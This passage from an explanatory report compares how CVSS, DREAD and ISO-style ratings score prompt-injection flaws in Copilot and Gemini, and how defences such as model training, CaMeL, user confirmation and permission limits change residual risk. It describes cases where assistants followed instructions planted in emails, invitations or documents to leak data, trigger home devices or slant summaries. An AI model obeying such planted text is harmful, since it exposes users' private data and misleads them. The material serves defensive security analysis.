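The raters agree completely on exploitability, so the gap comes from scope and integrity. Starting from NVD's answers, changing integrity from none to low would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.2. Changing only the scope would raise it to 8.6. With both changes, the sum of the subscores also gets the multiplier for changed scope:

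1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3

Neither rater explains its answers in its entry, but both sets of answers are defensible. The scope changes if Copilot counts as the flawed component and the mailbox and shared files count as separate systems, because the attack then reaches beyond the flawed component. It stays the same if they all count as one product, Microsoft 365.

The disagreement about integrity resembles the dispute over the word "tampering". EchoLeak didn't need to alter a stored file, which supports NVD's rating of no integrity impact. But Copilot did something its user never requested and concealed the reason, which supports at least a low rating. Under NIST's own glossary, that would be a loss of system integrity, even though NVD is NIST's database. Aim Security goes further than either rater and calls the result a "complete compromise of Copilot data integrity",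 although nearly all the harm it lists is disclosure.

EchoLeak received the maximum exploitability subscore, 3.9, even though Aim Security's researchers spent about three months studying Copilot. The attack also needed carefully worded text and specially designed links, according to heise online. CVSS doesn't count the effort of discovering a flaw. Its complexity metric concerns special conditions for carrying out the attack, and neither rater considered any important for EchoLeak. In DREAD, the three months would lower the discoverability rating, since a criminal who had to find the flaw alone would have a much harder task than one with a working example.

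The GCVE entry also includes a forecast from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model that estimates the chance of exploitation activity in the next 30 days. In November 2026, the estimate for EchoLeak was 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of vulnerabilities. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers more than a year earlier, though, and no unpatched copies remain. Someone might still try the attack, but the estimate is a poor measure of the danger to a Copilot user today.

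### Two Copilot flaws from 2026

The official case most like the supplier's email is CVE-2026-26133, which Microsoft published in March 2026. The security company Permiso found that text added to an email could change Copilot's summary of it and insert a believable security alert. In GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26133* (2026), Microsoft explains that the false alert could persuade the user to click a link that leaked data or opened a malicious site.

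The main effect on Copilot was therefore an altered summary. Microsoft still gave the flaw a CVE and rated it important, because the false alert could lead to a disclosure if the user clicked. If the planted text had only praised a paper offer, it would have received no rating under the severity table.

Andi Ahmeti, who found the flaw, was surprised less by Copilot following the instructions than by "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant's own display (Underhill, 2026, *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*). This is an observation rather than a measurement, but it supports rating the damage from altered output separately, since a reader who would distrust a stranger's email may believe the same claim when Copilot presents it.

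Microsoft scored CVE-2026-26133 at 7.1, according to GCVE (2026), and NVD hasn't added its own score. Microsoft rated it as a network attack that has low complexity and requires no privileges but does require user interaction. The scope is unchanged, and the effect is high on confidentiality and low on integrity, with none on availability.

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

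impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.78) = 4.22

The sum is 7.05, which rounds up to 7.1. This score counts effects on both confidentiality and integrity, although Microsoft says in its advisory that an attack is unlikely to affect both at the same time. An attack that only disclosed information would score 6.5, and one that only made limited changes would score 4.3. Both of those scores are medium, so the flaw is rated high only because its score combines the two effects.

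In *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft rates SearchLeak, the one-click flaw that Varonis found in Copilot's business version, as critical but gives it a CVSS score of only 6.5. Microsoft's severity table normally gives attacks that need a click the lower rating of important, and the company doesn't explain the exception. Its staff may have considered the flaw unusually easy to exploit, because the link pointed to a real Microsoft domain and security filters were unlikely to flag it, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

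NVD scored SearchLeak at 7.5. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401* (2026) lists a set of answers with that score, which differs from Microsoft's only in rating the attack as needing no user interaction. That answer accounts for the entire gap between the two scores, but it is hard to reconcile with an attack that starts when the victim clicks a link.

| Flaw | Microsoft's label | Microsoft's CVSS score | NVD's CVSS score |
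|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Critical | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| False alerts in summaries (CVE-2026-26133) | Important | 7.1 | None |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Critical | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Microsoft's labels and CVSS scores rank the two flaws from 2026 in opposite orders. A company that fixes the flaw with the highest CVSS score first would start with the false alerts, but one that follows the labels would start with SearchLeak. NVD gives EchoLeak and SearchLeak the same score, although only SearchLeak needed a click.

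All three entries have the same title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". Microsoft named these injections after the harm they could cause, which in STRIDE would be information disclosure rather than tampering.

### Four reports that Microsoft closed

In January 2026, the security engineer John Russell publicly disputed Microsoft's decision to close four reports about Copilot. According to the security company TecnetOne, the reports covered direct and indirect prompt injection that exposed the system prompt, a way around the limits on uploaded file types, and a way to run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. Microsoft replied that the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to the security blog HackingPassion.

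Microsoft argued that Russell had not crossed a security boundary because the effects stayed within the user's own session and he hadn't gained extra privileges or access to anyone else's data. By this reasoning, someone who runs commands in an isolated environment is using a space that Microsoft set aside for running code, but escaping from that environment would cross a boundary.

Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs. He took this as evidence that Microsoft had failed to validate them properly and that the problem wasn't an unavoidable limitation of language models. Others defended Microsoft, arguing that models can't reliably separate instructions from data.

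Russell's comparison is a fairly good reply to that defence, because if another assistant refuses the inputs, a vendor can prevent at least these particular attacks. But the comparison doesn't rebut Microsoft's main argument, since a preventable behaviour may still harm only the person who causes it. Claude's refusals also don't show that it would resist different wording.

According to TecnetOne, OWASP doesn't consider exposing a system prompt a vulnerability in itself, but does consider it a serious risk if the prompt contains secrets or the developer relies on it to enforce security rules. Microsoft's current classification also excludes system prompt extraction, although its earlier announcement listed extraction as a type of vulnerability whose severity depended on how confidential the prompt was. Microsoft's documents don't show whether it changed its position before or after Russell's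 reports.

Microsoft's argument is weakest for indirect injection, because the person who plants the text may not be the person using Copilot. TecnetOne mentions another researcher's case in which a Word document with hidden instructions made Copilot behave erratically and crash. If a colleague opens that document, the effect is still limited to the user's own session, but that user is the victim, whereas in direct injection the user is the attacker.

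### Which injections earn a reward

Vendors also make this distinction in their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Under the rules of its 365 Copilot programme, Microsoft typically doesn't pay for injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, for leaks of the system prompt, or for answers that are merely inaccurate. Russell's reports about the system prompt would therefore probably have earned nothing even if Microsoft hadn't closed them.

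Another Microsoft programme has slightly different rules, which exclude injections that produce content shown only to the attacker or decisions that affect only the attacker. This wording doesn't exclude the supplier's email, because the manager sees the slanted summary and may act on it. Under the Microsoft 365 Copilot rules, the email would qualify only if a slanted summary counts as a "security impact". Two Microsoft employees could reasonably reach different decisions about the same report.

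Both programmes also exclude types of flaw for which Microsoft is already investigating broad mitigations. This is sensible, since a vendor doesn't want to pay for hundreds of variations on a known problem. But the exclusion could be very wide for prompt injection. A researcher who finds a new wording that exposes another user's mail has shown serious harm, but Microsoft could treat it as another example of a weakness it is working on.

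These rules give researchers who want a reward or a CVE good reason to look for ways to steal data rather than ways to slant summaries. The small number of CVEs for attacks that only alter output is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare or harmless.

### What a CVE score covers

A CVE describes a particular flaw in named products. The entry for CVE-2026-26133 lists 20 affected applications, mostly for phones, and gives the version of each that contains the fix, so an administrator can check whether an employee's copy of Outlook is out of date. But the entry doesn't show how often Copilot would follow a different planted instruction. EchoLeak's score would also be 9.3 whether the email worked every time or once in twenty attempts.

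Gruss, like David C of the NCSC, blames the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. He told Goldman that a lasting fix would need either added controls or a new design. Aim Security warns that any application that relies on a language model and accepts untrusted input could be open to similar attacks. The company sells a defence against these attacks, but later findings support its warning. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in 2025, and researchers found other ways to leak data through Copilot the following year.

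Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" helps explain how a vendor can fix a flaw while the model remains susceptible. It refers to an assistant that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a researcher's account of another Copilot flaw from 2026, notes that Copilot has the first two by default because it reads company files and incoming mail. If Microsoft blocks one way of sending data out, the model may still follow the planted text.

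The official weakness categories also fit prompt injection poorly. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a general category for injection and the two flaws from 2026 under command injection. Both categories cover failures to neutralise "special elements", which suits SQL injection but not instructions in ordinary sentences. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) says that AI flaws in general are hard to classify and report because they often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models.

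Counting CVEs is also a poor way to compare products. Microsoft publishes entries for flaws it has already fixed on its own servers, and says it does so for transparency. A competitor that fixed the same kind of flaw without publishing an entry would appear to have a safer product.

A product's susceptibility can change without a new flaw or a fix. HackingPassion reports that Microsoft enabled Claude models by default in Copilot for most business customers on 7 January 2026. Russell had found that Claude refused inputs that Copilot accepted, so some customers' exposure to those attacks may have changed that day. Administrators who checked only the CVE list would not have learned about the change in models.

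## Can defences bring the rating down?

Most of the scores described so far are for systems without defences. A team that wants to use an application also has to estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once defences are in place. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) rates one set of threats with and without defences, for people who use Google's Gemini assistants to read mail, manage a calendar and control devices at home.

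In these attacks, someone sends the victim an email or calendar invitation, or shares a document, with instructions in its title. The instructions can take effect once the victim asks Gemini about their messages or upcoming events. Working on their own accounts, the researchers made Gemini open windows, turn on a boiler, delete a calendar entry, start a Zoom video stream and send an email's subject line to an outside server. Their list of 14 threats also includes disinformation, which another researcher had already demonstrated, and a worm that would spread by email, which they say attackers could build from the email theft.

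### The worst of four and the mean of six

Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rate a threat's impact on the victim's money, daily operations, safety and privacy, from negligible to critical, and keep only the worst of the four ratings. Opening a window is a minor operational problem because the user can close it. It is a severe safety problem because a burglar could climb in, and a critical privacy problem because someone could photograph the user at home, so the overall impact is critical. An average, such as the one used in OWASP's rating, would have been lower.

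For likelihood, they score six factors from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker, and take the mean.

| Factor | Meaning of 3 | Meaning of 0 | Typical threat | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | Tools that only specialised attackers own | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | A minor understanding of computers | A group of data scientists | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3 | 3 |
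| Knowledge | Nothing, or public information | How the assistant is implemented | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | Under a day | Months | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | None | Extensive, such as typing in personal details | 2 | 2 |

The likelihood of a typical threat without defences is

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

and with defences it is

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 = 1.17

A mean of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and a mean from 0.6 to just under 1.2 counts as "unlikely". None of the six factors measures how often the attack works, so "very likely" means the attack is easy to attempt. The score is therefore closer to exploitability in DREAD than to a probability.

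A matrix then combines likelihood with impact.

| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

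Thirteen of the 14 threats are rated very likely without defences. Phishing is rated only likely, because the victim has to enter details on a fake website. Risk ratings range from low to critical without defences, and none is above medium with them.

| Threat | Risk without defences | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm | Critical | Medium |
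| Phishing, stealing meeting details | Very high | Medium |
| Offensive content, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

### The 73% and the rating for disinformation

Nassi and colleagues conclude that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. The counts in their text give 10 of 14, or 71%. Their table has two rows for video streaming, which they demonstrated with both an invitation and an email, and counting both rows gives 11 of 15, or 73%. The difference is trivial, and both percentages depend on how they divided up the threats. For example, they count the boiler and the lights as separate threats, and both are rated high.

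The rating for disinformation matters more here, because disinformation is the closest of the 14 to the altered answers whose damage Tete rates as high. Nassi and colleagues put it at the bottom, with its impact listed as "negligible" in their table. However, the example of a *minor* safety impact in their scale is a user who sees disinformation, and they also call the impact minor in their text. A minor impact would raise the risk from low to medium, level with spam.

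Even a medium rating may be too low, because it covers the psychological effect of seeing false information but not what the user does afterwards. The spam rating has the same limit. In the demonstration, Gemini recommended investing in a crowdfunding project, yet the rating for financial impact is negligible. The phishing rating, however, includes the money a victim could lose after handing over card details.

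If the rating included what the user does next, the paper supplier's email would rank much higher. An office manager who overpays by £300 because of a slanted summary suffers a moderate loss, which the scale defines as $100 to $1,000. The risk would be high even if her decision to buy counted as extensive interaction and lowered the likelihood to "likely".

### How firm is "unlikely"?

The researchers estimated the ratings with defences and did not test them by building the defences and attacking them. They considered five defences: isolating the agents inside Gemini from one another, limiting how many tools can run in a row, checking inputs and outputs against fixed rules, comparing what the assistant would do with and without the outside content, and asking the user to confirm actions that follow from outside content. They reasoned that, with these in place, an attacker would need doctoral-level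 skill in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months.

The resulting mean of 1.17 is just below the limit of 1.2. If preparation took three weeks instead of several months, its score would rise from 0 to 1 and the mean to 1.33, which is "moderately likely". Under the paper's matrix, all six threats that had fallen to medium would then be high.

The estimates also don't distinguish between stronger and weaker protection. Nassi and colleagues assign all five defences to attacks that launch other apps, but only one, the limit on running several tools, to attacks that misuse a single agent's tools. Both groups get the same six scores, although getting past five defences would presumably take more equipment and time than getting past one.

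The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google responded that it had sped up work already in progress and added user confirmation for sensitive actions, better handling of suspicious links, and classifiers that detect planted instructions. It reran the researchers' attacks, along with many variations, and says this confirmed that the defences were robust, but it published no success rates. It also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out most of them on working products.

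In January 2026 the security company Miggo got past Google's new defences with another calendar invitation. According to Dataconomy (2026), Google was using a separate model to detect malicious prompts, but Miggo's instructions looked innocuous. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes the planted text as a simple payload. The attack leaked details of a victim's private meetings, and Google has since added further protection.

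Google's defences differed from the five that Nassi and colleagues had rated, so Miggo didn't test their estimate directly. But the case counts against the assumption that attacking a defended assistant takes a research laboratory. If Miggo needed months of preparation but only a laptop, ordinary technical skill and the victim's address, the mean would be (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.0, or "likely". The theft of meeting details would then be a high risk instead of a medium one.

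### Four ways to defend a hospital assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi do a similar exercise for the healthcare assistant whose prompt injection route they scored at 7.5. They treat each defence as a change to one CVSS metric. Stronger login checks raise the privileges an attacker needs, cleaning up text before it reaches the model raises the attack's complexity, and staff approval adds user interaction. They then recalculate exploitability and leave impact unchanged.

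They also rate each defence by the effort and disruption it involves, from 1 (a minor change by one engineer) to 4 (a programme across the whole organisation).

| Defences | Exploitability | CVSS score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 (high) | None |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 6.5 (medium) | 3 |
| Protect all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 (medium) | 2–3 |
| Clean up and separate the text the model reads | 2.22 | 5.9 (medium) | 1–3 |
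| Protect all five ways in, and require human approval for high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 (medium) | 2–4 |

Protecting only users' computers lowers the score least, because an attacker can take over an account instead. Handling the text more carefully lowers it further and may cost less. Human approval is the most expensive measure, yet it lowers the score no further than protecting all five ways in. The hardest necessary step sets the exploitability of the whole route, and once those five are protected, getting in is already as hard as getting past the approval.

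The paper supplier doesn't need any of those ways in, so better logins and protected computers would leave the exploitability of his email at 3.89. Careful text handling would lower it to 2.22, and approval by a person would lower it further to 1.62. Approval therefore helps more against an outsider's email than the table suggests, but only if the assistant is about to do something the manager can approve.

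These scores are also estimates. CVSS has only two levels of attack complexity, so a defence that stops half of all attempts can lower the score as much as one that stops 99%. Nagaraja and Bahsi raise the complexity to high for marking off untrusted text, a defence at cost level 1. That is generous, since models often ignored such marks in Ye and colleagues' role confusion experiments.

### Making a successful injection rarer

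Training a model not to follow planted text can make a large difference. OpenAI used its automated attacker to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed a sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct injection benchmark as the company's best production model from four months earlier. OpenAI also tested whether the model only seemed safer because it refused more or could do less, and found its normal capabilities unaffected.

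Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which people emailed a test copy of the agent OpenClaw to try to make it reveal a secret. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with written rules against acting on instructions in email. All 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but many of them probably repeated the same ideas. The challenge was about leaking a secret, so it doesn't show how easily an email could slant a summary.

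Anthropic's own figures for a Claude model released in February 2026 are less reassuring. VentureBeat reports that in one setting without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%, so a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not.

Developers who buy access to a commercial model usually can't retrain it. *INFUSE*, an October 2026 benchmark covering 19 models and 41,824 attack runs on long tasks, compares defences that don't require retraining. Telling the model in its instructions to resist injections was the most effective single measure, but its effect on usefulness varied by model. Classifiers built to check the safety of chat conversations did poorly on instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings.

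More generally, developers must retrain detectors for each new style of attack, according to Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) in *MINE*. Their own method keeps the passages most relevant to the user's question instead of looking for attacks, and it remained usable even against an attacker who adapted to it. It suits an assistant that answers questions from long documents, but it would probably do less against the paper supplier, whose planted sentence concerns the offer that the manager wants summarised.

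### What resistance costs in usefulness

A model can avoid following a planted sentence by treating it as ordinary content or by leaving it out, and the usual tests count both as success. But the manager's assistant is supposed to flag messages that need a reply, and a customer's "please confirm by Friday" is also an instruction. An assistant that dropped every instruction would be safe from injection but would fail to flag the customer's deadline.

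In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a test that distinguishes ignoring inserted text from treating it as content. In one example, the model has to list the universities in a text where someone has inserted a question about which state Stanford is in. A model that answers "California" has followed the insertion. One that includes Stanford in its list has treated the question as content, and one that lists only the other universities has ignored it. Security is the share of cases in which the model doesn't follow the insertion, and fidelity is the share in which it doesn't ignore the insertion.

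| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a training defence | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 61.6% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, settings and defences on 1,168 examples and found none that did well on both security and fidelity. Larger models changed the balance between the two but did not remove the trade-off. More reasoning before the answer was a partial exception, since the highest level raised security by an average of 12.6 percentage points and lowered fidelity by only 0.9.

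These results are consistent with OpenAI's finding that capabilities were unaffected, because a model can keep its general abilities and still drop a sentence from a translation. The insertions were fixed, mostly harmless questions, so the security figures are weak evidence of how well a determined attacker would do. The fidelity figures matter more, because a developer who looked only at attack success rates would not know that text was missing.

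Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, reports a smaller loss of usefulness with a different technique. It finds a pattern in a model's internal activations associated with obeying embedded instructions, then subtracts that pattern while the model reads tool output. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9% across five models. The models kept 93–100% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks, though the loss was larger on some tasks that required reasoning about the altered content. Other defences that Russinovich measured on capable models were more secure, but they either reduced usefulness by 22–89% or required retraining. The technique needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models rarely have.

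### Limiting what a successful injection can do

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that all of these methods depend on the model distinguishing trusted instructions from untrusted ones. Limits on the application's actions can hold even when the model gets this wrong.

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses two models to do this. One receives the user's request and writes a program that sets which tools to use and in what order. The other reads untrusted content but has no tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before each tool call. For example, if a planted sentence changes the address on an outgoing email, the software can block the message because the address came from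 an untrusted source.

If the manager asks for a summary of her mail, the plan contains no step for ordering paper, and nothing in the supplier's email can add one. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to an unprotected agent's, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest". The loss should be greater for open-ended requests such as "deal with whatever came in overnight", because the right steps then depend on what the messages contain.

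CaMeL wouldn't guarantee an accurate summary, though. The model without tools still has to read and describe the supplier's email, so it can still write that the offer is the best of the week.

Cutting permissions is simpler, but it also removes the convenience that led people to connect the tools. The proposal to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text has this drawback. Its author admits it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Nassi and colleagues also recommend fewer permissions, but they left this measure out of their ratings because they wanted to make existing features safe without relying on users to switch them off.

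Asking the user to confirm an action is a compromise, since the assistant keeps its tools but can't use the riskiest ones without approval. Its effectiveness depends on whether the user reads the requests. A manager who gets one a week probably will, but one who gets forty a day may approve them all. Nassi and colleagues counted confirmation as a defence, although it leaves much of the burden of stopping an attack on the user. They excluded a countdown with a cancel button because it puts that burden on the user.

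### Which DREAD factor does each defence lower?

| Defence | Factor it mainly lowers | Effect on the supplier's email |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model, or instructing it to resist | Reproducibility, and exploitability once simple wordings stop working | Slanted summaries and unwanted orders both become rarer |
| Detecting and removing planted text | The same two | The same, if the detector recognises the sentence |
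| Accepting content only from known senders | Exploitability | None if the supplier is already a contact |
| Confirmation by the user | Exploitability, because the attacker now needs the victim's help | Stops an order if the manager notices, but not a slanted summary |
| Fewer permissions | Damage | Blocks or limits an order, but not a slanted summary |
| Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of tools | Damage | The same |

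Google Calendar already offers the third defence by letting users show invitations only from senders they know. But Google warns that this may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts. Many of the likely attackers Nassi and colleagues describe, such as a spouse or a boss, would be known senders anyway.

None of these defences mainly targets discoverability, although the estimate for Gemini partly depends on secrecy. In that estimate, the knowledge factor is 0 because attackers would have to learn how Google built its defences. If that information leaked, attackers would again need only the victim's address, so the factor would return to 2 and the mean would rise to 1.5, or "moderately likely".

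Two defences can reduce expected harm equally and still leave very different risks. In the earlier example, with no defences, the supplier's sentence worked half the time and could cost the company up to £5,000, for an expected loss of £2,500. Training that lowers the success rate to 1% reduces the expected loss to £50, as does a £100 spending limit without training. With training alone, a rare successful attack can still cost £5,000. The limit caps the loss at £100 per order, though attacks still succeed half the time. A company that can't absorb a £5,000 loss should prefer the limit.

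### Does input validation work?

Tete recommends input validation against tampering, but a sentence has no fixed format to check. The nearest equivalent is a filter for known attack phrases, and David C warns against relying on one because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Miggo's invitation shows that even a model trained to recognise malicious prompts can miss one that reads like a normal request. A stricter filter will catch more attacks, but *ActGuard* (2026) notes that filters have to balance missing attacks against removing information the task needs.

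Validation is more useful after the model has produced its output. An order has a supplier, a quantity and a price, and ordinary code can check that the supplier is on an approved list and the price is below a limit. CaMeL applies rules of this type before each use of a tool. They don't depend on how the attacker worded the email, because they check only the action the assistant is about to take. A slanted summary has no such fields to check. And if the company already buys from the paper supplier, the approved list wouldn't stop a purchase from him, so the price limit would have to.

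### The risk that remains

In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June 2026. David C tells organisations to be wary of products that claim to stop it. How far a rating can fall depends on the application. For an agent, a team can lower both exploitability and damage by combining a resistant model with tight permissions. An assistant that only writes summaries has few permissions to cut, so its damage rating will hardly change.

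David C also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine their wording, and a series of failed tool calls may reveal them before they succeed. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave monitoring out of their exploitability scores because it doesn't make a single attack harder, though it can shorten the time an attacker has to do harm. Monitoring would help a company whose assistant can place orders. But if the assistant only writes summaries, the supplier's failed attempts cause no failed tool calls, and the log of a successful attempt contains an ordinary email followed by a plausible summary.
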